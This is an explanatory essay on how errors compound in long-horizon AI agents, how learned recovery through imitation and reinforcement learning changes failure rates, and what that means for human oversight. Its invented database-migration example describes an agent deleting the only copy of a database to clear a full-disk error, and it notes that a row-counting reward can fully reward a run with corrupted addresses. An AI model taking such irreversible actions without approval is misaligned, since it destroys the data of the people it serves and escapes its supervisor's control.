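# Does learned recovery from mistakes change how much oversight long-horizon agents need?

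## Errors, recovery and oversight in long tasks

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues one goal through many steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The steps are commands, clicks or calls to other software, and the goal may be a working program, a delivered order or a repaired website. A mistake early in a run can spoil everything that follows unless the agent or a person corrects it. Developers now train agents by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, and the agents learn, among other things, to notice and repair their own errors. This might let people step in less often, though it might remove only the errors that were easy to fix anyway.

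The difference matters more as runs get longer. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) draws 32 scenarios from everyday uses of AI, each made up of several tasks. On average, a scenario takes 90 calls to outside tools, a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and hours of running time. Some jobs last longer. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods.

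METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long an agent can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because none depends on another. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

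Agents still often fail at long tasks, and how often depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involve the software for running models. A finished run may also be worse than it looks. Gorman (2026), a software trainer, argues in his sceptical essay *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that many people who let coding agents run for days have simply not noticed that the code is broken. His evidence is mutation testing, in which a programmer plants small faults in the code to see whether its tests catch them.

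### Moving a customer database

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The job takes about 200 steps, including listing the old tables, creating matching ones, copying the records in batches, comparing the totals, and pointing the website at the new database. Three things go wrong during the move.

At step 30 the agent tries to load records whose dates are in a format the new database does not accept. The command fails with an error message. The agent reads the message, converts the dates and runs the command again.

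At step 80, the agent copies the billing addresses into the delivery address column. Both columns hold text, so the command succeeds, and the row counts match. Nothing looks wrong until parcels start arriving at accounting departments weeks later.

At step 150 a command fails because the disk is full. The agent makes room by deleting the old database, which has no backup. It had not yet copied several of the tables and cannot recover them. The earlier mix-up of delivery addresses can also no longer be corrected from the old database. Through step 149, anyone who noticed it could have copied the correct addresses again.

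A step is one action by the agent and the result it returns. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far; in current agents it is usually a trained language model. The harness is the software around the policy that runs the loop, executes commands and stores notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, uses "agent" for the policy alone, but the word ordinarily covers both the policy and the harness.

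An error is a wrong action or belief that leaves the task in a worse state but may still be corrected. A failure is a run that ends without reaching its goal, or that causes harm. The date format error never became a failure. The swapped addresses were an error for 70 steps, until the deletion made them part of a failure. Self-recovery means the agent resolves its own error through further actions, without outside help, as it did at step 30.

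Some recovery needs no learning. Prakash describes durable execution, in which the harness records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts, skips the steps it has finished and rebuilds its state from the record. This would protect the migration from a power cut at step 120, but it would not fix the delivery addresses, because the harness would have recorded the bad copy as a completed step.

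Learned recovery depends on how the policy was trained. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Standard language model training, which raises the probability of the next word in existing text, is a form of behaviour cloning. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) makes this point about models that produce video. Experts' records mostly show migrations that went well, so a policy trained only on them has seen few failed commands and even fewer repairs.

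Reinforcement learning lets the policy act for itself, scores the result with a reward, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In the multi-turn version, the policy carries out a whole sequence of actions, such as all 200 steps on a disposable copy of the database, and usually receives one reward at the end. It encounters its own errors along the way, and the runs in which it repairs them tend to score better. But the reward reflects only what the final check measures, so if the check counts rows without comparing addresses, a run with swapped addresses can still receive the full reward.

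### If nothing can be repaired

The simplest model of a long task leaves recovery out. Let p be the probability that a step is right, the same at every step, and let any wrong step ruin the run. The run then succeeds only if all N steps are right:

P(success) = p^N

At p = 0.99 the chance of success is still 50.5% after 68 steps and drops below one half at step 69. For the 200 steps of the migration it is 13%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

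H = ln(s) / ln(p), rounded up to a whole step

| Chance that a step is right | Length at which success falls below one half | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 13% |
| 0.995 | 139 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 82% |
| 0.9995 | 1,386 steps | 90% |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues take this as good news, because an improvement that looks trivial on a short test can add hundreds of steps to that length. But the last row shows that a company that wants nine migrations in ten to succeed needs an agent that errs only about once in 2,000 steps.

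Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument famous in 2023. That March, at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, he presented a slide claiming that autoregressive language models are doomed. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens already written. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is p^N with p = 1 − e and N = n. LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the case in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

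In a Twitter thread preserved on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun also granted that training can make e smaller but held that it cannot remove the problem. He had in mind a mechanism that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes for text. After one error, the model chooses every later token based on a corrupted beginning. Similarly, in the migration, every query that reads a delivery address after step 80 reads a wrong one.

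The conclusion depends on errors being independent and equally likely at every step, and on the model never correcting itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions for illustration and note that real models violate them.

The formula's result depends more than it seems to on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose half of all migrations are easy and the agent never errs in them, while in the other half it errs at 2% of steps. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, yet 51% of the migrations succeed, against the 13% that the formula gives, because the errors are concentrated in runs that had already failed. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Fridman replied by asking whether a model might correct itself, which challenges the other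 assumption, that an agent cannot recover from an error.

That one matters more for oversight. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes any system people use. His alternative model has two states, on track and off track, and a system that goes off track has some chance of getting back at each step. If this model fits the data better, he writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". Training can then make recovery more likely as well as making errors rarer, and LeCun's reply about shrinking e does not address recovery.

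LeCun's n counts tokens while the migration's N counts actions, and the two can give very different impressions. Taken literally, the token version implies that a million-token output has an even chance of being right only if the model errs less than once in 1.4 million tokens. But many wrong tokens do no damage, because an agent can draft a bad command, see the flaw and rewrite it before running anything. The action is the more useful unit for the people who supervise the agent, since a mistake reaches the database only when the agent acts.

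Even with actions as the unit, p^N treats every mistake as fatal to the run, the failed command at step 30 as much as the deletion at step 150. People who have run migrations would disagree, and a supervisor has to decide which of the two deserves her time.

### What oversight costs

Oversight load is the human effort that goes into a run. It has three parts:

load = (number of interventions × effort per intervention) + routine watching and review

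An intervention is any time a person stops, corrects or approves the agent. Prakash remarks that businesses have long arranged their work around the scarcity of human attention, and long-horizon agents appeal to them because the agents are expected to need less of it. There is little research on the subject. Chen and colleagues first found 1,419 papers for their survey, but only ten dealt with the theory of failure in long tasks, the limits of reliability or the oversight of long-running agents, so they had to search for more.

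The number of interventions is easy to count, but it can be a poor measure of a supervisor's workload. In an invented example, an agent makes about eight errors over four migrations at p = 0.99. Six are failed commands that the supervisor sorts out in two minutes each, and two are miscopied columns that take her half an hour each to trace. She also spends 20 minutes on each migration watching and checking, which brings the total to 152 minutes. If the agent learns to repair every failed command by itself, interventions drop from eight to two, but the total falls by only 8%, to 140 minutes, and the average intervention becomes more than three times as long. Interventions will fall faster than workload whenever the errors the agent learns to repair are the ones that were quick to fix. A large saving would have to come from watching less, which is safe only if silent errors are rare or some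 other check catches them.

Recovery could also move the intervention points, the moments in a run when a person or a monitor can stop, correct or approve the agent. A supervisor has reason to step in at every error message if the agent cannot repair anything, but if it can, stepping in at step 30 wastes her time and may interrupt a repair that was going well. Her attention is far more useful just before step 150, when refusing the deletion would save both the tables that the agent has not copied and the only correct set of delivery addresses. No error message marks the deletion as dangerous, so she has to know beforehand that deletions need approval.

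Learned recovery can also reduce the number of failures without reducing the most severe ones. Suppose that of 100 unsupervised database migrations, 25 halt at an error message with the old database intact and 5 permanently lose records. If the agent learns to get past most error messages, the halted runs might fall from 25 to 5. Total failures would then fall from 30 to 10, but 5 migrations would still lose records, making up half of all failures instead of a sixth. A company that looked only at the failure rate could reasonably decide to reduce oversight, even though the losses it most needs to prevent would be as frequent as before.

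Mistakes like deleting the old database could even become more frequent. The agent deleted it to get past a full-disk error, which worked in the narrow sense that the next command ran. If the agent had stopped and asked, the supervisor would have lost a couple of minutes.

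## Why imitation compounds errors, and what makes an error recoverable

The formula p^N treats one wrong step as the end of a run. Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's example, explains how one mistake can end a run even when mistakes are easy to undo. The policy learns what to do in the situations the expert encountered. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never faced, where its training doesn't show it what to do. It is then likely to make another mistake and move even further from the situations it was trained on.

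*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a self-driving car that has learned from recordings of a human driver. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the car's policy learns to rely on the previous action. When the car brakes once by mistake on the road, that brake becomes its previous action, so it keeps braking. The same policy would do very well when tested on new recordings, because the previous action in them is always the human's.

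### One mistake and the rest of the run

A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the contents of both databases in the migration. The horizon H is the number of steps in a run, written N above. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π. The expert's policy is π*. The error rate ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. A developer can estimate ε by testing the policy on demonstrations it did not train on.

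Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ H²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Until then it has stayed on the expert's path, which is why ε applies. Suppose that it never gets back, and pays the full cost of 1 at each of the H − t + 1 steps from t to the end. The expected cost is then

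Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, H

which is less than H²ε. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps left to suffer for it. At ε = 0.001, doubling a run from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected cost from 4.9 to 18.8, almost four times as much.

The definition of ε allows the worst case, in which the learner never gets back to the expert's states after a mistake, because ε measures errors only on those states. A policy with ε = 0.001 agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on the expert's states but may be wrong every time on all others.

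The bound is also tight, meaning that this growth does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model is trained with the previous correct item as its input, but in use it receives its own previous output instead. By Kääriäinen's formula, an error rate of 0.1% in training can lead to about 284 mistakes in a sequence of 1,000.

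Such examples show what a policy with error rate ε might do, but a policy cloned from expert data does not always behave that way. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example from Ross and Bagnell's paper, behaviour cloning matches the expert exactly after a single demonstration.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

If the trouble is that the learner has no training on the states it gets itself into, the obvious remedy is to train it there. Ross and colleagues did this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

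1. The expert performs the task a few times, and the developer trains a policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The new policy performs the task by itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert looks at every state the policy reached and notes the action she would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these notes to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The developer goes back to step 2 and, after many rounds, keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

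After the address mix-up in the migration, for example, the expert reading the log would write next to step 81 that the agent should copy the correct column again, an instruction that no recording of a faultless migration contains.

Early policies make so many mistakes that they can reach states no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore allow a variant in which the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds and gradually fewer later.

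After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the horizon H, at least one of the policies DAgger trains provably has a low error rate in the states it visits. That rate is at most the error rate that the best single policy in hindsight has on all the data collected, plus a term of order 1/H. If the learner's model is too small to copy the expert, or lacks information the expert has, even that best policy makes errors, and DAgger doesn't remove them.

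The method also takes a lot of the expert's time. Spencer and colleagues consider it impractical in many settings because a person has to supply the right control quickly while the machine does something else. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds that experts probably give worse labels when they are not in control, since they cannot feel the effect of their choices. A database expert can at least read the log at her own pace, but 200 steps per run is still a lot to read.

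### The price of a single mistake

How much DAgger helps depends on what one mistake costs if someone competent takes over straight afterwards. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving everything after that to the expert. The recoverability μ is the smallest number for which

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) ≤ μ

holds for every action a in every state s that can come up. (Ross and colleagues write u.) A low μ means a forgiving task. After the failed date import at step 30, an expert would have the migration back on track within two steps, so that mistake costs at most 2. After the deletion at step 150 no expert could bring the missing tables back, and every remaining step counts as a loss.

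A simple thought experiment connects μ to the cost of a whole run. Imagine a series of runs in which the learner starts and the expert takes over, after 0 steps, after 1 step, after 2 steps and so on up to H. The run with no learner steps costs J(π*), and the run with H learner steps costs J(π). The gap between them is the sum of the gaps between neighbours in the series. Neighbouring runs differ at only one step, t. In both, the learner picks the actions before t and the expert picks the actions after it. At t itself, the learner chooses in one run and the expert in the other. Adding up the gaps gives

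J(π) − J(π*) = Σ E[Q*(s_t, π(s_t)) − Q*(s_t, π*(s_t))], summed over t = 1, …, H

where s_t is the state that the learner has reached through its own actions. This is the performance-difference lemma, for which Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, cite work going back to 1960. It is an exact identity, with no assumption about how the learner came by its policy. Whenever the learner and the expert agree, the term is zero. Whenever they disagree, it is at most μ. So if they disagree at a share ε of the learner's own steps,

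J(π) − J(π*) ≤ μHε

The table compares the bounds for ε = 0.001.

| Steps in the run (H) | Expected cost if the learner never gets back | H²ε | μHε with μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 5 |

At 1,000 steps, H²ε equals the maximum possible cost of a run, so the bound guarantees nothing. The other bound is 5, which amounts to one mistake per run that adds 5 to the cost.

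The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is the error rate on the expert's states in H²ε but on the learner's own states in μHε. A cloned policy that errs on 0.1% of the expert's states and never recovers from an error will err on 37% of its own steps over a 1,000-step run. Reducing ε to 0.001 on the learner's own states is the hard part, and DAgger uses the expert's labels to do it.

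Errors can therefore compound either because the learner does not know how to recover, which training on its own states can fix, or because recovery is impossible. Training cannot lower μ for an irreversible action, since the definition already assumes that the best available expert takes over immediately after the mistake. Changing the task can lower it. If the company in the migration had kept a backup, restoring the deleted database would have taken a few steps.

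μ is also a worst case, so one terrible action sets it for the entire task, however rarely the agent takes that action. The identity charges each mistake its own price, and the result can be very different. Take an invented agent that makes two mistakes on average in a 200-step run. Of its mistakes, 95% cost 2 steps and 5% cost 100. The expected cost is 2 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100) = 13.8 steps, whereas the bound, with μ = 100, is 200. Of the 13.8 steps, 10 come from the rare, expensive mistakes.

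Some researchers use "recoverability" to mean the agent's skill at recovering, which training can improve a great deal even when the task's μ stays the same. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) introduces RECON, an imitation method that predicts whether the current policy would return to states like the expert's if it continued by itself for 5 or 15 steps. The predictions correlated strongly with outcomes in real runs, and more strongly for policies trained with RECON than for those trained with the older method it builds on.

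### Tasks with and without a way back

Spencer and colleagues built three small decision problems that isolate the effect of recoverability. Each has one good state with no penalty, and every other state carries a penalty of 1 per step. The expert takes action a1 in the good state and would take a2 in any other. Because the expert starts in the good state and never leaves it, the demonstrations contain only a1.

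In the simplest problem, the action a2 returns the agent to the good state from any state in one step. A cloned policy can still accumulate a loss of order H²ε, because its training data contains no examples of a2. When a DAgger learner makes a mistake, the expert labels the resulting state with a2, so the learner can be trained to recover from it. In another problem recovery takes k steps, and in the last it is impossible.

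| Way back to the good state | Cloning | DAgger | DAgger's bound at H = 1,000, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | order H²ε | order Hε | 1 |
| k steps | order H²ε | order kHε | 5 for k = 5 |
| None | order H²ε | order H²ε | 1,000 |

Cloning does equally badly on all three problems, so a supervisor cannot tell from its failures whether the task makes recovery difficult or the agent just never learned how to recover.

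Rajaraman and colleagues proved a more general counterpart to the row without a way back. For any learner with n demonstrations, there is a task with |S| states on which it does worse than the expert by at least order |S|H²/n. The result also covers a learner that consults the expert during its n runs, as DAgger's does. The proof relies on states the learner has never visited, where it knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. It has to guess, and in the constructed task a wrong guess is ruinous. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on cloning. This is compatible with the bound μHε, which becomes H²ε when a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run.

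A learner that knows how the environment responds to its actions can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for that setting. Its bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows with H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of steps, which makes the bound about 32 times smaller at 1,000 steps. The algorithm copies the expert in states the demonstrations cover, and elsewhere chooses actions that lead to states the expert tends to visit.

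It is harder to say how often mistakes in real tasks are easy to recover from. Liu and colleagues argue that a low μ is an unrealistic assumption wherever the stakes are high, because it requires every wrong action, in every state, to add little loss. In their method, the expert takes over only when the learner's next action would add more loss than some threshold p. If that happens at a share δ of steps, the total extra loss is at most pH + δεH². With p = 0.005, δ = 0.01 and the same H and ε as before, this bound is 5 + 10 = 15, with no assumption about μ. But the method needs an expert, or a good estimate, to identify high-loss actions before the learner takes them.

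μ also determines whether an expert's corrections are worth paying for. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the states that the expert labels instead of whole runs. Their version of DAgger asks about one randomly chosen state per run, and its extra cost is at most of order μH log B/n after n labels, where B is the number of policies the learner can choose from. They compare this with the best guarantee for cloning. If the total reward of a run can be as high as R, corrections are the better buy as long as one costs much less than R/μ times as much as a recorded step. With R = 1,000 and μ = 5, that ratio is 200. If a single mistake can cost the whole reward, the ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears.

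Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robots with runs of 1,000 steps. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels. The gains were larger on the harder tasks and slight on two of the easier ones.

### When copying is enough

Practitioners have long noticed that plain cloning often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer and colleagues tested it on seven standard control benchmarks with 25 demonstrations each, and in nearly every case its score was within the expert's own margin of variation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. They concluded that the benchmarks are too easy to show compounding, since a large enough network can copy the expert and bring ε down to nearly zero.

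They also describe a middle case, in which the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly but the demonstrations include some trouble and its repair. If the learner gets into any given state at most C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most CμHε. With C = 20 and the usual numbers, this bound is 100, between the 5 and the 1,000 in the earlier table. A developer with a simulator can find out which states the learner gets into and give the matching demonstrations more weight in training. Exact weights remove the factor C without further work from the expert. Records of migrations that include failed commands and their fixes are more useful for this than records of perfect migrations.

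A stronger challenge came in 2024, when Foster and colleagues proved that cloning need not depend on the horizon at all. Li and Zhang restate the result. With n demonstrations, the extra cost is at most of order

R log B / n

and H does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for a finished task, then R = 1, and the guarantee for 1,000 steps is the same as for 10.

The result requires cloning with log loss, the usual training loss for language models. Log loss penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, it measures how probable the policy makes the expert's entire sequence of actions, so keeping it low keeps whole runs close to the expert's.

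The old bound, H²ε, is consistent with the new one because ε can fall as demonstrations get longer. Suppose that n demonstrations of H steps provide nH equally useful examples, and that the error rate per step falls to about log B/(nH). Substituting this rate for ε in H²ε gives H log B/n, which is the new bound for a task whose total cost can reach H. The additional examples in longer demonstrations offset the added risk of a longer task. This fails if the expert follows a separate rule at every step, because log B then grows with H and the quadratic growth returns.

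The other conditions are strict. This form of the theorem requires that the expert always do the same thing in the same state, that the learner's model be able to represent the expert's policy, and that the demonstrations come from the same expert the learner is trained to match. Later work has relaxed these conditions one at a time, and interaction has tended to become necessary again.

A small model learning from a large one will often be unable to represent everything the expert does. Viano and colleagues show that if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs, it only has to represent how good each action is, which can be much simpler. They prove that without this interaction, that is not always enough. In their tests, the expert was a network 64 units wide, and their interactive method had its largest lead over cloning and DAgger when the learner's network was much narrower.

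A robot that chooses joint angles from a continuous range will never match the expert's angles exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, 2025) prove that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, which is much faster than quadratic growth. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% a step is about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps.

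The result is surprising because it holds in stable systems, where disturbances die away if nobody does anything. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that do not reveal which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, simple policy that imitates the expert will destabilise one of the systems. The theorem covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including reinforcement learning on recorded runs.

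Simchowitz and colleagues found that, in simulation, errors grew less when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time, or when it was a diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. The problem is milder for an agent that types commands, since it can reproduce a command exactly.

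**Noisy experts.** This case is closer to language-model agents, whose teachers are often other models that make occasional mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. They prove that when η is larger than about 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows exponentially with H.

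The reason resembles p^N, but here it applies to the teacher. Only a fraction (1 − η)^H of the demonstrations are free of noise. At η = 0.01, that is about one in 7 for 200 steps and one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A learner that does its own runs and asks the teacher what to do at each state avoids this problem, because a bad answer at one step does not send the rest of the run off course. The number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, and in some cases does not grow at all.

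Sriraman and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each token. The tasks were adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving grade-school maths problems. On-policy training did about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean, and far better when it was noisy.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

All of these bounds are for imitation, where a learner tries to match an expert. Multi-turn reinforcement learning usually relies on a reward instead of an expert, but like DAgger, it trains the learner on states that its own actions lead to.

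The performance-difference identity holds for any policy, so it also applies to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent's performance gap relative to a competent engineer is still the sum of the losses from each of its actions in the states it reaches. μ also keeps its meaning. Reinforcement learning can make the agent less likely to delete the old database, but a deletion would do as much damage as before.

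DAgger's guarantee of a low error rate depends on an expert who supplies the right action for every state the learner visits, so it does not carry over to an agent that receives only a single reward at the end of a run. After 200 steps, that reward shows that something in the run went well or badly, but not what. The agent also has to come across a successful repair before any reward can reinforce it. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) describes this as a search through possible outcomes whose number can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 200 two-way choices, that is about 10^60 outcomes.

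Swamy's thesis develops methods that learn recovery without such a search, for instance by starting practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. This works best if the learner can follow the expert's path from there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition under which learners that can't follow it can still avoid quadratic compounding.

Adversarial imitation is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer infers a reward from demonstrations and trains the learner on it, so the learner can correct its behaviour in states the expert never visited. According to Liu and colleagues, the bound for these methods grows in proportion to H instead of H², but they need more data than cloning and are hard to get working. Because the bound depends on demonstrations, it does not apply directly to an agent that learns only from whether its runs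 succeed.

Even when practice works, it covers only the states the agent reaches while practicing. An agent trained on disposable databases with plenty of disk space may first encounter a full disk at a customer's site, leaving it in much the same position as a cloned policy that has left the expert's path.

A reward can reflect how much damage a mistake does, while an expert's label shows only that the agent should have done something else, whether the mistake wasted two steps or destroyed customer records. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that methods like DAgger neither need nor benefit from information about how harmful each action is. An agent that is bound to make some mistakes should make the less harmful ones, and a reward that reflects the damage pushes it to do so.

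Imitation is also harder when the expert has information the learner can't see. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking tasks. The expert had access to the full state of the simulation, while the learner had only a few recent observations. Copying the expert became less competitive with reinforcement learning as random motor noise increased. Training the expert with extra noise could make it a better teacher.

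Song and colleagues also note that such an expert never demonstrates actions taken only to gather information. An engineer who knows the old database well does not open records to check which column holds the delivery addresses, so an agent that imitates her will not learn to check. Reinforcement learning can teach the agent to check if the reward depends on the addresses being right.

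## How repair changes the chance of failure as tasks get longer

Suppose training teaches an agent to repair many of its errors. If every error were repairable, errors would stop accumulating. In Miranda's two-state model, an agent that goes off track with probability 0.03 at each step and returns with probability 0.25 is soon on track 89% of the time, and this figure is the same after 100 steps as after 100,000. But the model leaves out errors that can't be repaired, such as a migration agent deleting the only copy of a table.

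*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies 95 failed runs and, in an appendix, adds a state for permanent failure to its model of a run. A run is clean while nothing is wrong, contaminated while it carries an error the agent has not repaired, and failed once the damage is permanent. The table gives the probability of each state at the next step.

| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
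|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Errors occur at rate q, are repaired at rate r, and turn into failures at rate b. The database migration became contaminated at step 30, when the date import failed, and was clean again within two steps. From step 80 it contained the swapped addresses, and the deletion at step 150 made them permanent.

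Wang and colleagues set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. Without repair, 11% of runs reach 100 steps without failing. With r = 0.25, 64% do. The values are illustrative, so these results show how repair works, not how reliable any real agent is.

### How much repair buys

In this model, an error ends either in repair, with probability r/(r + b), or in failure, with probability b/(r + b). At r = 0.25 the agent repairs five out of six errors, so a run contains six errors on average, including the one that causes failure. On average, each error comes after 1/q = 33.3 clean steps and lasts 1/(r + b) = 3.3 steps, so the mean time to failure is 6 × 36.7 = 220 steps. Without repair, the first error leads to failure after an average of 53 steps, 33 before the error and 20 after it.

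The general formula is

mean time to failure = 1/q + T, with T = (1 + r/q)/b

where T is the mean time left from the moment of the first error. Repair raises T from 20 steps to 187.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. It starts at zero, because an error has to come first, and then levels off at roughly

q × b/(r + b)

which is the chance of an error times the chance that the error proves fatal. With r = 0.25 this comes to 0.005, against 0.03 without repair. A constant hazard is just the formula p^N with a different p. Repair has raised p from 0.97 to about 0.995, but survival still shrinks by the same proportion at every step.

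| Repair rate r | Share of errors repaired | Mean steps to failure | Survive 100 steps | Survive 200 steps | Survive 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53 | 11% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 0.25 | 83% | 220 | 64% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 387 | 77% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 687 | 87% | 75% | 23% |

The last row has the highest repair rate possible with b = 0.05, because every error ends after one step. Even so, fewer than a quarter of the runs reach 1,000 steps. Repair slows the accumulation of failures but would stop it only if b were zero, meaning that no error ever did permanent damage before the agent fixed it.

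Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on r, but r is the only rate they vary. When r is 0.25, the mean time to failure is 220 steps. Doubling r alone raises it to 387 steps, halving b alone raises it to 407, and halving q alone raises it to 420. A company may find b the easiest of the three to change, because backing up the old database reduces b without any training.

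Longer tasks can cancel out the whole reduction in failure rate that repair brings. An agent without repair fails on 57% of 50-step tasks, and one with r = 0.25 fails on 60% of 200-step tasks. A company that makes its tasks four times as long when repair improves will therefore see about as many failures per task as before. But each task covers four times as much work, so a supervisor who rescues every failed run spends about a quarter as much time per unit of work.

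Surviving runs also need checking because some end contaminated. Of 100 runs without repair, 5 reach step 100 clean and 6 reach it contaminated. With r = 0.25, 58 reach it clean and 6 contaminated. The reviewer's chance of picking a contaminated run from the finished ones falls from more than half to 9%, but the number of contaminated finished runs stays the same.

### Failures that skip the error stage

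Deleting the old database would have destroyed the uncopied tables even if every earlier step of the migration had been right. To represent such actions, let a clean run also fail outright with probability d = 0.001 at each step. The agent cannot repair these failures because the run skips the contaminated stage, where the agent could have noticed a mistake.

Without repair, they make up d/(d + q) = 3% of all failures. With r = 0.25, the other failures become rarer, and the share of these rises to

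d / (d + qb/(r + b)) = 17%

Outright failures also become more common in absolute terms. The chance that a 100-step run ends in one rises from 3.1% without repair to 7.1% with it, because more runs last long enough to reach the dangerous action.

An agent that eventually repaired every error would still fail about once in 1,000 clean steps. That risk makes little difference for an agent that already fails every 53 steps, but it limits how long an agent that repairs almost everything can run before it fails. Requiring a supervisor to approve every deletion reduces d, while better repair does not change it.

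### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every error has the same chance of repair at every step, but in practice an agent that has just failed may be more likely to fail again. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In repeated runs of a tool-use benchmark called Toolathlon, the chance that a call strayed from the standard path was 22.7 percentage points higher when the previous call had strayed. Task difficulty could explain part of such patterns, since harder tasks make both the first error and the next one more likely. The Toolathlon comparison holds the AI model and the task fixed, so it is stronger evidence than the SWE-agent figures.

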